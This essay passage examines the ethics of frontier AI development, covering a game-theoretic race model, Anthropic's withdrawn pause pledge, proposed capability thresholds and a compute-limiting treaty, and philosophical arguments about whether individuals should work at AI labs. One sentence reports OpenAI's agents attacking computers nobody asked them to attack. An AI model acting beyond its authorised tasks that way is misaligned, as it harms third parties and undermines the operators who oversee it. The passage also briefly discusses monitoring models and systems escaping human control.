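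They think the real payoffs are different. They lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both countries race, because countries in a hurry take less care and because misaligned AI is only one of the dangers. Someone could use perfectly obedient AGI to seize power. A country afraid of falling behind for good might start a war to prevent it. AI could also make nuclear war more likely, for example by helping one side find the other's submarines and missiles, which would make a first strike look less suicidal. The winner of the race would face these dangers too.

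They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because AGI may not let its owner dominate anyone. A short lead might not be enough, and rivals could shorten it by stealing the model or sabotaging the data centre that trains it. If AI progress became extremely fast, the leading country might have a long lead but lose control of its own AI.

| | A holds back | A races |
|---|---|---|
| **B holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 3, B gets 0 |
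| **B races** | A gets 0, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

With these payoffs, A does equally well whether or not it races if B holds back. Two countries that trusted each other could therefore both hold back, and neither would have a reason to switch. But if B races, A does better by racing too. If A's choice had no effect on B's, even a slight doubt that B would hold back would be enough reason for A to race.

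The case for restraint therefore depends on whether holding back makes a rival less likely to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that races convinces its rivals they must race too, and that a country that holds back can still negotiate with them. Suppose B is certain to race if A does, and races with probability *s* if A holds back. By holding back, A gets 3 × (1 − *s*) on average. In the original table A gets 2 by racing, so it should hold back if *s* is less than one third. In the revised table A gets only 1 by racing, so it should hold back if *s* is less than two thirds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do about a rival certain to race whatever happens, because they doubt any real rival is like that.

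They also mention, but set aside, the possibility that extinction would be much worse than domination by a rival. If a race between the two countries were worth −1 to each, A should hold back even if its rival was certain to race. However, a rival who raced alone might also cause extinction, so losing could be worth much less than 0. A would then need to know how much its joining the race would add to the danger.

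People who favour racing sometimes add that it does little harm to safety research, since safety researchers need more capable AI anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if racing doubles the pace, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it.

Much safety research also consists of testing AI for dangerous abilities or aims, and a warning from these tests is of little use to a developer who cannot stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple model from Carlsmith, in which developers stay safe as long as their AI is no more capable than they know how to handle. Safety research raises this limit and testing shows how close developers are to it, but they must still be able to stop in time, and competition makes stopping harder. Laws, treaties and public debate also take time, and no advance in machine learning can replace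 them.

The point about warnings is hard to answer, because even someone who thinks safety research depends heavily on better AI can accept it. It is also a problem for a careful developer, whose tests may be better than anyone else's but lower the risk only if the developer acts on a bad result even as its rivals continue.

The comparison between countries and companies is loose. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count a developer as racing only if speed is its main goal, and Amodei denies that his strategy is to rush to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. A company can take part in AI development without making speed its main goal. But if it falls far behind, it loses much of the influence that was supposed to justify taking part, so it is under pressure to go nearly as fast as the leader.

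### Whether one company should stop alone

On some theories of rational choice, people in a prisoner's dilemma should choose as if they were also choosing for everyone who reasons as they do. This might imply that a careful company should stop, since it wants all the others to stop. Carlsmith replies that some developers seem willing to continue whatever anyone else does. Their choices don't depend on reasoning like Anthropic's, so Anthropic cannot influence them in this way.

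Stopping alone might also gain very little time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the whole United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by a single American company would gain less time. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

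Critics of Anthropic answer that this argument covers only the research that would stop and leaves out how people would react. It is hard to name a company that has closed a business worth billions because it might kill everyone. If Anthropic did so, politicians, the public, and employees of other AI companies and their friends might take the danger far more seriously. Anthropic's warnings would also become very difficult to dismiss as advertising.

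This effect could be large, but it has no precedent, so nobody can estimate it with much confidence. The nearest example is Coxon's resignation, which made news around the world. Four days later Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that he repeated Coxon's diagnosis without naming him. But the resignation may not have influenced Amodei, who gave other reasons for the essay, including an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack.

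Closing the company would also have lasting drawbacks. Some of its researchers would probably move to less careful companies. It could no longer study frontier models of its own or show rivals that a safety practice was affordable.

Some defenders of continuing capabilities research compare it to keeping nuclear weapons, since many people want every country to disarm but would not want their own to disarm alone. The comparison is imperfect because nuclear weapons are supposed to deter an attack, while a careful company's AI doesn't deter anyone from building a dangerous one. Amodei claims that well-made AI will be one of the best defences against AI that other people build carelessly or misuse. If he is wrong, the comparison gives a careful company little reason to continue.

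Anthropic's owners might not let it stop. A reader of Carlsmith's post asked whether investors would replace a chief executive who tried. The reader understood that an independent trust controlled three of Anthropic's five board seats in 2024, but that shareholders with a large enough majority might be able to change the trust. Anthropic has since raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public, so many more people now have money at stake.

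Carlsmith thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race alone and turn to campaigning, or to safety research that it gives away. He wishes he were more confident that the company would do this if that time came.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in 2023, gave people some reason for that confidence. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company said it would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its AI reached the next level of capability. The wording was slightly softer than many people remember. In the passage PC Gamer quoted, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in these circumstances.

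The company dropped this commitment in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a reason close to the careful-developer argument. If one developer paused while the others continued, the least careful companies would decide how fast AI advanced, and the careful one could no longer do its safety research. Anthropic admitted that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

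The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are stricter, and the company says it cannot promise to follow them on its own. Some of its commitments apply only when it is confident that other relevant developers are following the recommendations too. In terms of the race table, Anthropic used to promise to hold back, and now promises to do so if the others do.

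When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also said the old policy had pushed it to develop better safeguards against people who want to make biological weapons. Within months of the old policy's introduction, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones. California, New York and the European Union later required developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks.

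Anthropic had also expected clear warning signs that would persuade rivals and governments to act, but it did not get them. Its models passed quick tests of biological knowledge, which did not prove they were dangerous, and longer studies finished only after more powerful models had come out. The US government had also turned its attention to competition and economic growth. Some protections Anthropic had in mind for later models, such as security against the most capable foreign intelligence agencies, seemed impossible for one company to achieve.

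This history supports the claim that a leader can set norms, at least when they require little sacrifice. Rivals readily wrote their own policies. But Anthropic could not rely on them to accept an expensive pause, and without their participation it gave up its own commitment. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments didn't make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Three months earlier, Carlsmith had written that he was wary of counting on Anthropic to do good things at great cost to its business.

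Critics thought the change would make the race worse. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described a vicious cycle in which weaker commitments speed up development, and faster development gives companies a reason to weaken their commitments further. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who thinks Anthropic has always paid too little attention to the harm that existing AI does, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety". When the Center for AI Safety organised its statement against Anthropic in November, it cited the February decision as evidence that the company is not safe.

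The critics have a good point about trust. The promise to pause was useful because it bound Anthropic before the company had a dangerous model that it badly wanted to sell. Without the promise, outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's judgment when the pressure on it is greatest. But a promise that the company did not expect to keep would have given people false confidence, and Anthropic changed it openly before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word.

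The change also weakens the argument for a careful developer. If competition makes a careful company relax its standards as AI becomes more powerful, its risk moves closer to its rivals' just when the difference matters most. This is the row of the invented example where the company's own risk is 18% instead of 10%, and joining the race does harm.

### What companies did after calling for a slowdown

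By September 2026, Amodei wanted to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about aligning dangerous models from the weak ones they had then. He thinks they can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed three steps. First, companies would let independent evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that OpenAI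 would do so too.

Altman's promise is a good example of one leader following another, though letting inspectors in is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down. Infobae's writer criticized the whole plan on similar grounds, saying that Anthropic would let others watch what it did, but any actual slowing depended on someone else.

That was a fair description in September, but on 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. It was also moving more than 100 staff to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). OpenAI disclosed the same day that it had interrupted work on its strongest models in September to improve safety and security, at a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit, 2026, *Sam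 Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*).

So companies can slow down alone, at least briefly. Anthropic's delay is at least six weeks. Six weeks is less than an eighth of the shorter of the periods Amodei thought would greatly reduce the risk. The delay doesn't seem to have alarmed investors. The company's shares rose almost 16% on the day of the announcement, although a single day's price can move for many reasons. A delay long enough for a rival to take the lead would be a better test.

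### Limits that apply to everyone

The two companies also want rules that would reduce the disadvantages of restraint. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed on 30 November that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and raise the limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if people no longer understood it. Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards. For the first threshold, the main question would be whether people could reliably monitor the model's actions.

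OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture the gains from letting a model reason step by step, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A limit on perplexity alone might therefore redirect the race towards other kinds of progress, so the effect of the thresholds depends heavily on the other evaluations OpenAI wants to use. OpenAI calculated its published figures on its own private code, so outsiders can't check them. It also didn't say who would enforce the limits or what governments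 would do.

Amodei would prefer legislation. He wants Congress to require tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such rules would also help with antitrust law, which competitors may break if they agree among themselves to slow down. For that reason, Amodei had already asked for the government's help with coordination in September.

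Enforcement could change a developer's choice in the original race table. Suppose a penalty is subtracted from the payoff of anyone who races. If the penalty is more than 1, a developer who expects the others to hold back will hold back too, because 4 minus the penalty is less than 3. If it is more than 2, holding back is best even when a rival races. A weak penalty can therefore sustain an agreement among developers who trust each other, but a stronger one is necessary when they do not. In both cases, the penalty works only if somebody can detect the cheating.

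The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute shows what this might take between countries. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to everyone else. It would measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform, and apply these limits:

| Operations used to train a model | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
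| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10²² | Allowed without approval |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already public when the institute wrote the draft, took about four times the maximum to train. People could keep using existing AI, but nobody could train a much larger successor.

To enforce the limits, the coalition would locate existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would check what the chips were doing, and intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would help find secret projects. The coalition would also ban research into better training algorithms for frontier AI, because such algorithms could let developers keep making AI more capable without larger training runs.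 Countries that refused to join could face sanctions, and the coalition could disrupt their projects if necessary.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also favour international cooperation, and point out that rivals managed it during the Cold War. They are less sure about *deterrence*, in which countries threaten to sabotage or bomb any project that gets too far ahead. This might delay those projects, but a mistaken attack on a data centre could lead to nuclear war. Deterrence would also become less effective as better algorithms made huge data centres unnecessary.

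The treaty also has serious difficulties. Its drafters concede that the political will for it does not exist, and that the United States would have to give up its lead in AI. Amodei wants to keep that lead. He supports negotiating with China but also restricting the sale of advanced chips to it, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his view that no slowdown should let China overtake the United States. China may well refuse an agreement that leaves it permanently behind, which makes Amodei's approach hard to combine with the treaty.

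Carlsmith supports this kind of restraint in principle, though he worries that it could concentrate power. He thinks Anthropic should be ready to join a good version of it. He believes that only the prospect of someone else building superintelligence could justify trying to build it. A company that relies on this argument therefore has a strong reason to help bring about an agreement that would remove the justification for its own work.

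Its capabilities research may have the opposite effect. Training frontier AI takes thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide, and the treaty depends on this. Every discovery that lets developers train an equally capable model with fewer chips makes cheating easier, even if the most careful company makes the discovery.

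## Whether an individual may take part

The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*, described a chemist called George who has just finished his doctorate and cannot find work. George is in poor health, and his wife has to work, which is hard on their small children. An older colleague can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes chemical warfare. The colleague says he isn't keen on it either, but that if George refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will probably push the research harder.

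Judged only by its results, taking the job seems right, since George's family gains and the weapons research goes more slowly. Williams thought utilitarians, who judge acts by how much they add to overall welfare, would find this answer obvious, and he objected to that. He did not say that George must refuse. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) explains that he objected to the reasoning, which makes George as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for his own acts. Most people feel specially responsible for their own acts. George is also committed to opposing such weapons, and Williams thought that people who gave their own commitments no more weight than anyone else's would not really have any.

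Utilitarians reply that people should also ask whether a commitment is worth having. George's integrity may matter a great deal to him, but it does little for anyone killed by the keener chemist's weapons.

AI researchers can be in George's position. Even if capabilities research raises the total risk, one researcher might lower it by taking a job that a less careful person would otherwise have. The research could also be good on the whole while a particular person does harm in it. But Williams's argument depends on George already thinking the work is bad. It gives researchers no reason to refuse a job if they believe, like those Josh H had in mind, that their work helps to make AI safe.

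Williams thought George was too obscure for his choice to set an example for others. Obscurity is less of an obstacle in AI, where Coxon's resignation made news around the world. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist, left the wartime project to build the atomic bomb once it became clear that Germany would not build one. He didn't expect his departure to affect the project. But he later helped to found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control, and he shared a Nobel Peace Prize for that work. People remember Rotblat because he succeeded, so we can't tell from his story how much an ordinary refusal achieves.

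### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

George's colleague relied on *replaceability*, the extent to which someone else would do the same work if a given person declined. *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003), the Polish translation of the 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", begins with a similar case. A scientist who develops chemical and biological weapons agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, truthfully, that someone else will do the work if he doesn't.

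Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) summarises the philosopher Glover's answer. He accepts that an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong, but thinks people claim this far too readily. For example, they see that their donation won't end a famine and conclude that it will do nothing, although it may save someone's life. They also overlook harm that is spread thinly. Suppose 100 villagers each have 100 beans for lunch, and 100 bandits each take one bean from every plate. No villager would notice losing one bean, but together the bandits take all the food. Glover counts each bandit as having stolen one lunch.

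A researcher who says that one person can't affect a whole field may be making the same mistake as the bandits. But the bean example doesn't cover a researcher who would be replaced. If another bandit would replace anyone who dropped out, the villagers would go hungry whoever joined the raid.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) partly supports the appeal to replaceability. He imagines 100 trapped miners whom four people can save by standing on a platform. Four others are already willing to do it, and you could save ten people elsewhere. You should save the ten, because the miners would live without you, even though your equal share of the credit for joining the rescue would be 20 lives. By the same reasoning, a replaceable researcher may do much less harm than an equal share of the field's harm.

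Parfit then limited this reasoning. If two men shoot someone at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him, neither man makes a difference, given what the other does, but it is absurd to say that neither does wrong. Parfit concluded that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. To avoid blaming bystanders, he counted only the smallest group of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently.

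Two further examples help show when someone belongs to such a group. In both, one person tricks the victim into drinking a poison that will soon cause a painful death, and another person then kills the victim painlessly. In the first, the killer simply wants the victim dead, and Parfit thinks both people act wrongly. In the second, the killer acts only because the victim is already dying, and does so to save someone else's life. Parfit thinks this killer acts rightly and only the poisoner is at fault.

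If building powerful AI is harmful, people who build it only because reckless rivals will do so anyway, and who would stop if the rivals did, are more like the killer who saves a life, while people who would carry on regardless are more like the other killer. Carlsmith thinks only the prospect of someone else building superintelligence could justify trying, which makes his defence better on this test than that of Amodei, who would have other reasons to continue. But the defence can't work for everyone. If two companies were each building AI only because the other was, either could end the race by stopping, so neither could say that stopping would make no difference.

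Four years later Parfit changed his mind. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft from 1988, he said that the mistake had been his and that we never need to appeal to what a group does together, because it is enough to ask what each person had reason to expect. If someone loses nothing by refusing to take part, and there is even a slight chance that enough others will refuse too, then refusing is the better choice. Some philosophers still defend the earlier view. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* argues that an act can be wrong because it is one of a harmful set, even if merely taking part has no moral weight of its own.

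Parfit's later argument doesn't settle George's case, because a lone refusal there has a cost. It hands the work to someone keener. Suppose that refusing alone makes the outcome worse by *c*, that a successful boycott would improve it by *g*, and that *t* is the probability that your refusal turns a failed boycott into a successful one. Then refusing has better results on average when

*t* × *g* > (1 − *t*) × *c*.

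If a boycott would do 1,000 times as much good as a lone refusal does harm, *t* has to be about one in a thousand. Whether one person should refuse therefore depends heavily on what others are likely to do.

In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, Ellen (2024) argues for refusing such jobs collectively. Ellen thinks that even safety researchers do harm at these companies, partly because they help the companies recruit idealistic capabilities researchers and reassure politicians. If careers advisers stopped recommending the jobs, a whole community might withdraw its support. A reader replied, much as George's colleague did, that someone less skilled and less worried about safety would take each job. The reader thought people should probably even take capabilities jobs, since managers can easily dismiss a safety researcher who warns of disaster, but less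 easily a worried engineer.

The reader is probably right about a single vacancy that the company can easily fill. Ellen could still be right about a large group, if each member can be confident that the others will refuse. The 1,200 employees who signed the open letter in July 2026 did act together, though signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a job.

### One researcher among 6,000

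One of the experts who replied to 80,000 Hours estimated an individual's effect. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would enlarge the field by only 1/6,000. The respondent thought the benefits of having someone who fears AI in an influential position were likely to be much larger.

Suppose AGI is ten years away and all 6,000 researchers contribute equally. One more researcher would bring it about 15 hours closer. If a year's delay would reduce the risk of extinction by 0.2 percentage points, those 15 hours would raise that risk by about three in a million, or roughly 27,000 expected deaths among people now alive. Parfit warned against ignoring such small chances. A nuclear engineer can't dismiss a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, especially when many components each carry that chance every day.

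Earlier AGI might also save lives, and dividing by 6,000 shrinks this benefit as well as the harm. If a year's acceleration does more harm than good, so will 15 hours'. The figure therefore helps only when we compare it with benefits that don't shrink in the same way. The respondent makes such a comparison, with people in mind who might lead a new area of safety research or shape their organisation's decisions. But someone with that much influence over safety may also have more than average influence over capabilities.

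Another respondent thought that the best researchers and engineers produce a large part of the progress. Suppose that 60 of the 6,000 produce half of it. Each of these 60 would bring AGI about a month closer, and each of the others about seven hours. The 60 would also be the hardest to replace, and a company that offers someone many times the usual salary presumably doubts that the next candidate would do as well. The argument from replaceability is therefore weakest for the people who get the best offers.

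This respondent also argued that a talented person who chooses safety research over capabilities research has twice the effect, by speeding up safety and slowing capabilities. That is true only if the person is equally good at both and safety research doesn't need the capabilities work they give up.

Even a replaceable person's refusal usually has some effect. The replacement has to leave another job, and that employer may need a replacement too. The chain ends when somebody enters the field who otherwise wouldn't have, or when an employer leaves a post empty. The refusal slows the research a little if the empty post is at a capabilities company, but it may do harm if the post is at a safety organisation. So people can't work out the effect of refusing just by asking whether the company would fill the job.

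A third respondent thought the most important factor is whether the leading companies can trust one another enough to agree on safety rules. In this respondent's view, a capabilities job would be worth taking if the person could honestly make one company 1% less likely to believe that another would betray it, but a tenth of that might be too little. It is hard to see how anyone could measure such an effect, and the respondent advised people who can't judge it to stay out of capabilities research. The respondent also thought that an employee with an idea that would bring AGI six months closer should probably not tell their employer.

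### Pace's exceptions and Chan's replies

In their debate, Pace and Chan cared more about whether anyone has a good enough reason to join than about small average effects. Pace offered four reasons, and Chan answered each.

| Pace's reason for joining | Chan's reply |
|---|---|
| You have a concrete way to prevent the catastrophe, even with only a 10% chance of success | Few people who join have one, and most join largely for money or status |
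| You can limit the damage from inside, or resign publicly and start a reform | Very few people have managed this, which is why everyone cites the same example |
| You can use a senior position to tell the public that the company may kill everyone | Nobody does this, because nobody could build a $10 billion company while saying it |
| You can at least make sure that someone opposed to extinction has some power | Most people who thought they were in this situation were wrong |

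The usual example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher whose resignation from OpenAI was very influential. Chan guessed that, of the thousands of people who had cited safety as a reason for joining a company, fewer than ten met any of the four conditions.

Pace himself had doubts about the fourth reason. If half the Nazis had secretly opposed Nazism and joined to provide some opposition, they would have supplied half the party's strength. He suggested that opponents should contribute less than 5% of an organisation's resources, and guessed that nobody should use this reason when the danger is extinction or permanent takeover.

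Chan's reply about public warnings looks weaker than it did in 2024. Hubinger has warned publicly that AI may kill everyone, yet he kept his job at Anthropic, and investors still bought its shares. However, Pace imagined a leader who begs the public to shut the whole industry down, which a company may find much harder to tolerate than talk of danger from its staff.

Chan allowed one main exception, for research that needs either access to a private model's inner workings or more computing power than outsiders can get. The company must also let the researcher pursue it freely, and the researcher must be able to resist money and peer pressure. Chan thought almost nobody meets all these conditions, partly because companies tend to hire agreeable people. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised some independent evaluators the same access as employees, which should make the exception even rarer.

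Chan also thought people who could get these jobs nearly always had better options, such as independent research, policy work or evaluating AI for a nonprofit. Pace doubted this. He estimated very roughly that the companies employed 200 people in safety and policy, far more than outside organisations could hire, so if they left, most would end up in ordinary technology or finance jobs. But he agreed that fewer people should work at the companies, and he would rather many of them "go home" than stay.

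In the comments, Pace turned his first exception into a rule that nobody should use safety as a reason to contribute to a project that may cause extinction unless they have a concrete plan for preventing it. To guard against self-deception, he proposed that recruits could publish, before starting, what the company would have to do to make them leave. They could then meet three trusted people every quarter and promise to quit if any two of them said they should. He suggested himself, Chan and Kokotajlo as the three. If a company refused to hire anyone on these terms, he would take that as a sign that nobody could ethically work there.

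Chan thought few people would make such promises and few of those who did would keep them. Both agreed that someone could test this with real applicants. Friends have an advantage over a company's own safety policy, because they gain nothing if the person stays. But they can't force anyone to resign, and the person may have grown used to the salary by the time they ask.

Pace's rule would exclude some useful people. A researcher whose work makes extinction only very slightly less likely may still save thousands of lives on average without having a plan for preventing the catastrophe. Pace replies that he distrusts probabilities when nobody can explain how the good result would come about. According to Pomona College, Glover had a similar worry that if people believed harmful work was acceptable whenever it made no difference, they would invent bad arguments that their own work made none.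 Glover discusses the possibility of letting only a few people know that such work is acceptable. Pace's rule protects against the same abuse without secrecy, but it sometimes forbids work that would do good.

### Working at a harmful company

Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but doesn't believe his decision to work there depends on this. He argues that someone may be right to work at an institution that makes the world worse, as long as their own work there makes it better.

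He begins with a presumption against such jobs. New employees usually strengthen whatever an institution is already doing, so people who join a harmful one should expect to do harm. What a particular person does there can outweigh this, but they have to look closely at the individual case and allow for their own bias. Even a job with good results must not violate a moral duty, and it may also have to fit a policy that the person would want others who reason the same way to follow. The policy matters because a hundred researchers who all think "my joining makes little difference" are in effect making one large decision.

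Carlsmith doesn't work through these conditions in detail. He relies on a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows meet them, including Hubinger at Anthropic and others at institutions he thinks are more likely to be harmful. If the intuition is right, it disproves the rule that nobody should work for a harmful institution. But it doesn't help a new applicant much, because Carlsmith knows these people and their work, and the applicant has only their own opinion of themselves.

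Carlsmith's conditions for himself are easier to apply. He wants to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave, or see his Anthropic shares lose value. He intends to stay in touch with people who disagree with the company, and would consider it a strong reason to leave if the job kept him from writing publicly as much as he wants. If he comes to think that joining was a mistake, he hopes to admit it and leave. These safeguards resemble Pace's, but only Carlsmith decides whether he has broken them.

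One reader thought Carlsmith's post read like a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic, and complained that he had ignored the option of working against the company, for example as a lobbyist or diplomat for an international treaty. Another reader replied that Carlsmith weighs the arguments differently. The complaint about alternatives is still a good one, because George had to choose between the laboratory and unemployment, whereas most people who can get a job at a frontier AI company can get a good job elsewhere. Carlsmith says that much of his uncertainty is about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, but he chose not to explain his thinking on this.

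The experts who wrote to 80,000 Hours disagreed about which jobs are safest to take. One thought that junior staff learn more than they contribute, and was most wary of senior jobs in fundraising or publicity. Another supported taking very senior roles to lobby for safety from inside, but opposed taking junior ones for that purpose. The second expert worried most that people change without noticing. They make friends with AI researchers, come to admire the systems, and end up thinking the risk is exaggerated, without hearing any argument that would have convinced them at the start.

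A third advised employees to spend at least 95% of their time doing their job well and the rest questioning the company's decisions, because managers listen more to good performers. This is sensible advice for a safety researcher, but if someone's job is to make AI more capable, doing it well may cause the harm.

### Whether sincere belief is an excuse

A person can do the wrong thing without deserving blame. Parfit gives the example of Hitler's parents. It would have been wrong for them to have him if they had known what would follow, but they couldn't have known. So when we blame people, we should ask what they had reason to believe at the time. Parfit also thought blame should not depend on luck, so that a failed murderer is as guilty as a successful one. On this view, researchers who take an unreasonable risk with everyone's lives are no less to blame if AI turns out well.

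Many capabilities researchers sincerely believe their work does good. Drake Thomas, who works on capabilities at Anthropic and thinks his work there reduces the risk on balance, argued on LessWrong that merely taking such a job doesn't usually violate a moral duty, because the people who take it don't believe it does the harm critics see in it. Pace disagreed, arguing that someone who works hard for a company that turns out to be a fraud has some responsibility to help the victims, even if they knew nothing about the fraud. The law sometimes holds manufacturers and employers liable for harm they did not intend.

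Thomas conceded that critics could reasonably accuse many people at the big companies of negligence or wilful ignorance, and that this could be a serious failing, but thought most people would fail in the same way. Another reader replied that most people never seek a job with so much power over others, and that those who do have a greater duty to use it well.

Pace's examples show that people can owe something for harm they didn't foresee, but not that those people were bad, since a careful manufacturer may still have to pay for an accident. Nobody could compensate anyone after human extinction, so any duty has to be a duty to find out beforehand what the work may lead to.

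Parfit's standard is useful here because it is based on what people had good reason to believe. He says explicitly that unreasonable beliefs can't justify an act, even if they are sincere. People who accept that AI may kill everyone already know why they should examine their work carefully. If they can say why they think their work lowers the risk, and what would change their mind, they have a much better excuse than colleagues who have never asked whether theirs does.

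### Whether stigma drives away the wrong people

Josh H feared that condemning capabilities research would leave it to careless people. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller wants critics to condemn the researchers as well as the research. In a discussion on LessWrong, he urged critics to call people in the industry evil and ostracise them, then forgive those who resign and speak out. He thinks the public will conclude that critics don't mean it if they say an industry may kill everyone's children but stay friends with the people who run it. He also thinks a decade of polite persuasion has failed.

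Miller points out that campaigners against slavery, landmines and chemical weapons all relied on stigma. He doubts that regulation would work without stigma, because the police and soldiers who enforce a ban must believe it is right.

One reader thought that stigma works only once most people agree, and that a small group that calls its opponents evil may just make itself unpopular, as militant vegans had. Miller answered that polls already show most people are worried about AI. But people can worry about AI without wanting to shun an engineer who works on it. The same reader suggested blaming chief executives first, since campaigns against other dangerous technologies had targeted companies and leaders and mostly left researchers alone.

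An alignment researcher at OpenAI said in the discussion that the tactic wouldn't work. The researcher found a comparison with a Nazi official abhorrent and said that such talk didn't encourage anyone to engage with the people who made it. This is only one person's reaction, and someone under attack has an interest in calling the attack ineffective. But the researcher takes the danger seriously and works on safety, and is the kind of person Josh H wants the companies to employ.

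Pace takes a position between the two. He thinks most people at the big AI companies are contributing to the worst atrocity in history, and he supports stigmatizing their jobs. But he wouldn't call most of them evil, because he thinks many would behave decently in other circumstances. His approach is more accurate than Miller's if Parfit is right that a wrong act doesn't always deserve blame.

Josh H and Miller disagree partly about whom stigma deters. Suppose 1,000 people would take capabilities jobs if there were no stigma, and 300 of them are careful about safety.

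| Whom stigma deters | Careful people left | Others left | Careful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Half of the careful and a tenth of the others | 150 | 630 | 19% |
| A fifth of each group | 240 | 560 | 30% |
| A tenth of the careful and half of the others | 270 | 350 | 44% |

Josh H fears the outcome in which half of the careful people leave. Even then, 22% fewer people would do the research, so someone who thinks speed is the main danger might accept the loss of care. But if companies can replace those who leave with more people like those who stayed, the research will go on as fast as before and the people doing it will be less careful. The case for stigma therefore also depends on how easily companies can replace researchers.

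Moral criticism would presumably affect mostly people who care about morality, which supports Josh H. But Miller's proposal works through shame and lost friendships, which careless people also dislike. Chan thought people join these companies largely for money and status. If he is right, making the job disreputable could deter many applicants who never think about safety.

Neither side offered data on this. A good study would ask people with job offers from frontier AI companies about their attitude to safety before they decided. It could then measure how acceptance rates changed at one company after a public campaign against it, such as the November 2026 statement against Anthropic, and compare this with the change at companies that were not targeted. Researchers could also randomly assign some applicants to read the criticism before saying whether they would accept an offer, though applicants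 may answer differently when no real salary is at stake.

The study would need to record who filled the jobs that people turned down, because losing a careful applicant matters less if the replacement is equally careful. Josh H would be right to worry if careful people refused much more often than others and the companies then hired people who cared less. If careful people refused no more often than others, the evidence would favour Miller. Public resignations can't settle the question, because people who leave for moral reasons often announce it, while someone who quietly turns down an offer because their friends would disapprove leaves no record.

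## Why people who fear AI still work at AI companies

Josh H suspected that "some or many" people who fear AI work at AI companies because they don't think capabilities research is bad. If he is right, these people accept that AI may cause extinction or takeover but deny that their work does harm. The belief would be a crux for them because they would leave if they changed their minds about the harm. Someone who would find another reason to stay may hold the belief sincerely, but it isn't what keeps them in the job.

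One good example is enough to show that some people who fear AI but work at AI companies deny that their work is harmful, but showing that many do requires evidence about numbers. Josh H also suggested that they deny it because they think progress in safety depends on progress in capabilities. He could be right that they deny it but wrong about why, since they might think their work is harmless because their employer is unusually careful.

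### What people say about their own work

Drake Thomas does capabilities research at Anthropic because he thinks it reduces existential risk on balance. He put the chance that his work there is a horrible and immensely harmful mistake at around 25%, and he thought capabilities work at other AI companies was probably quite bad for the world.

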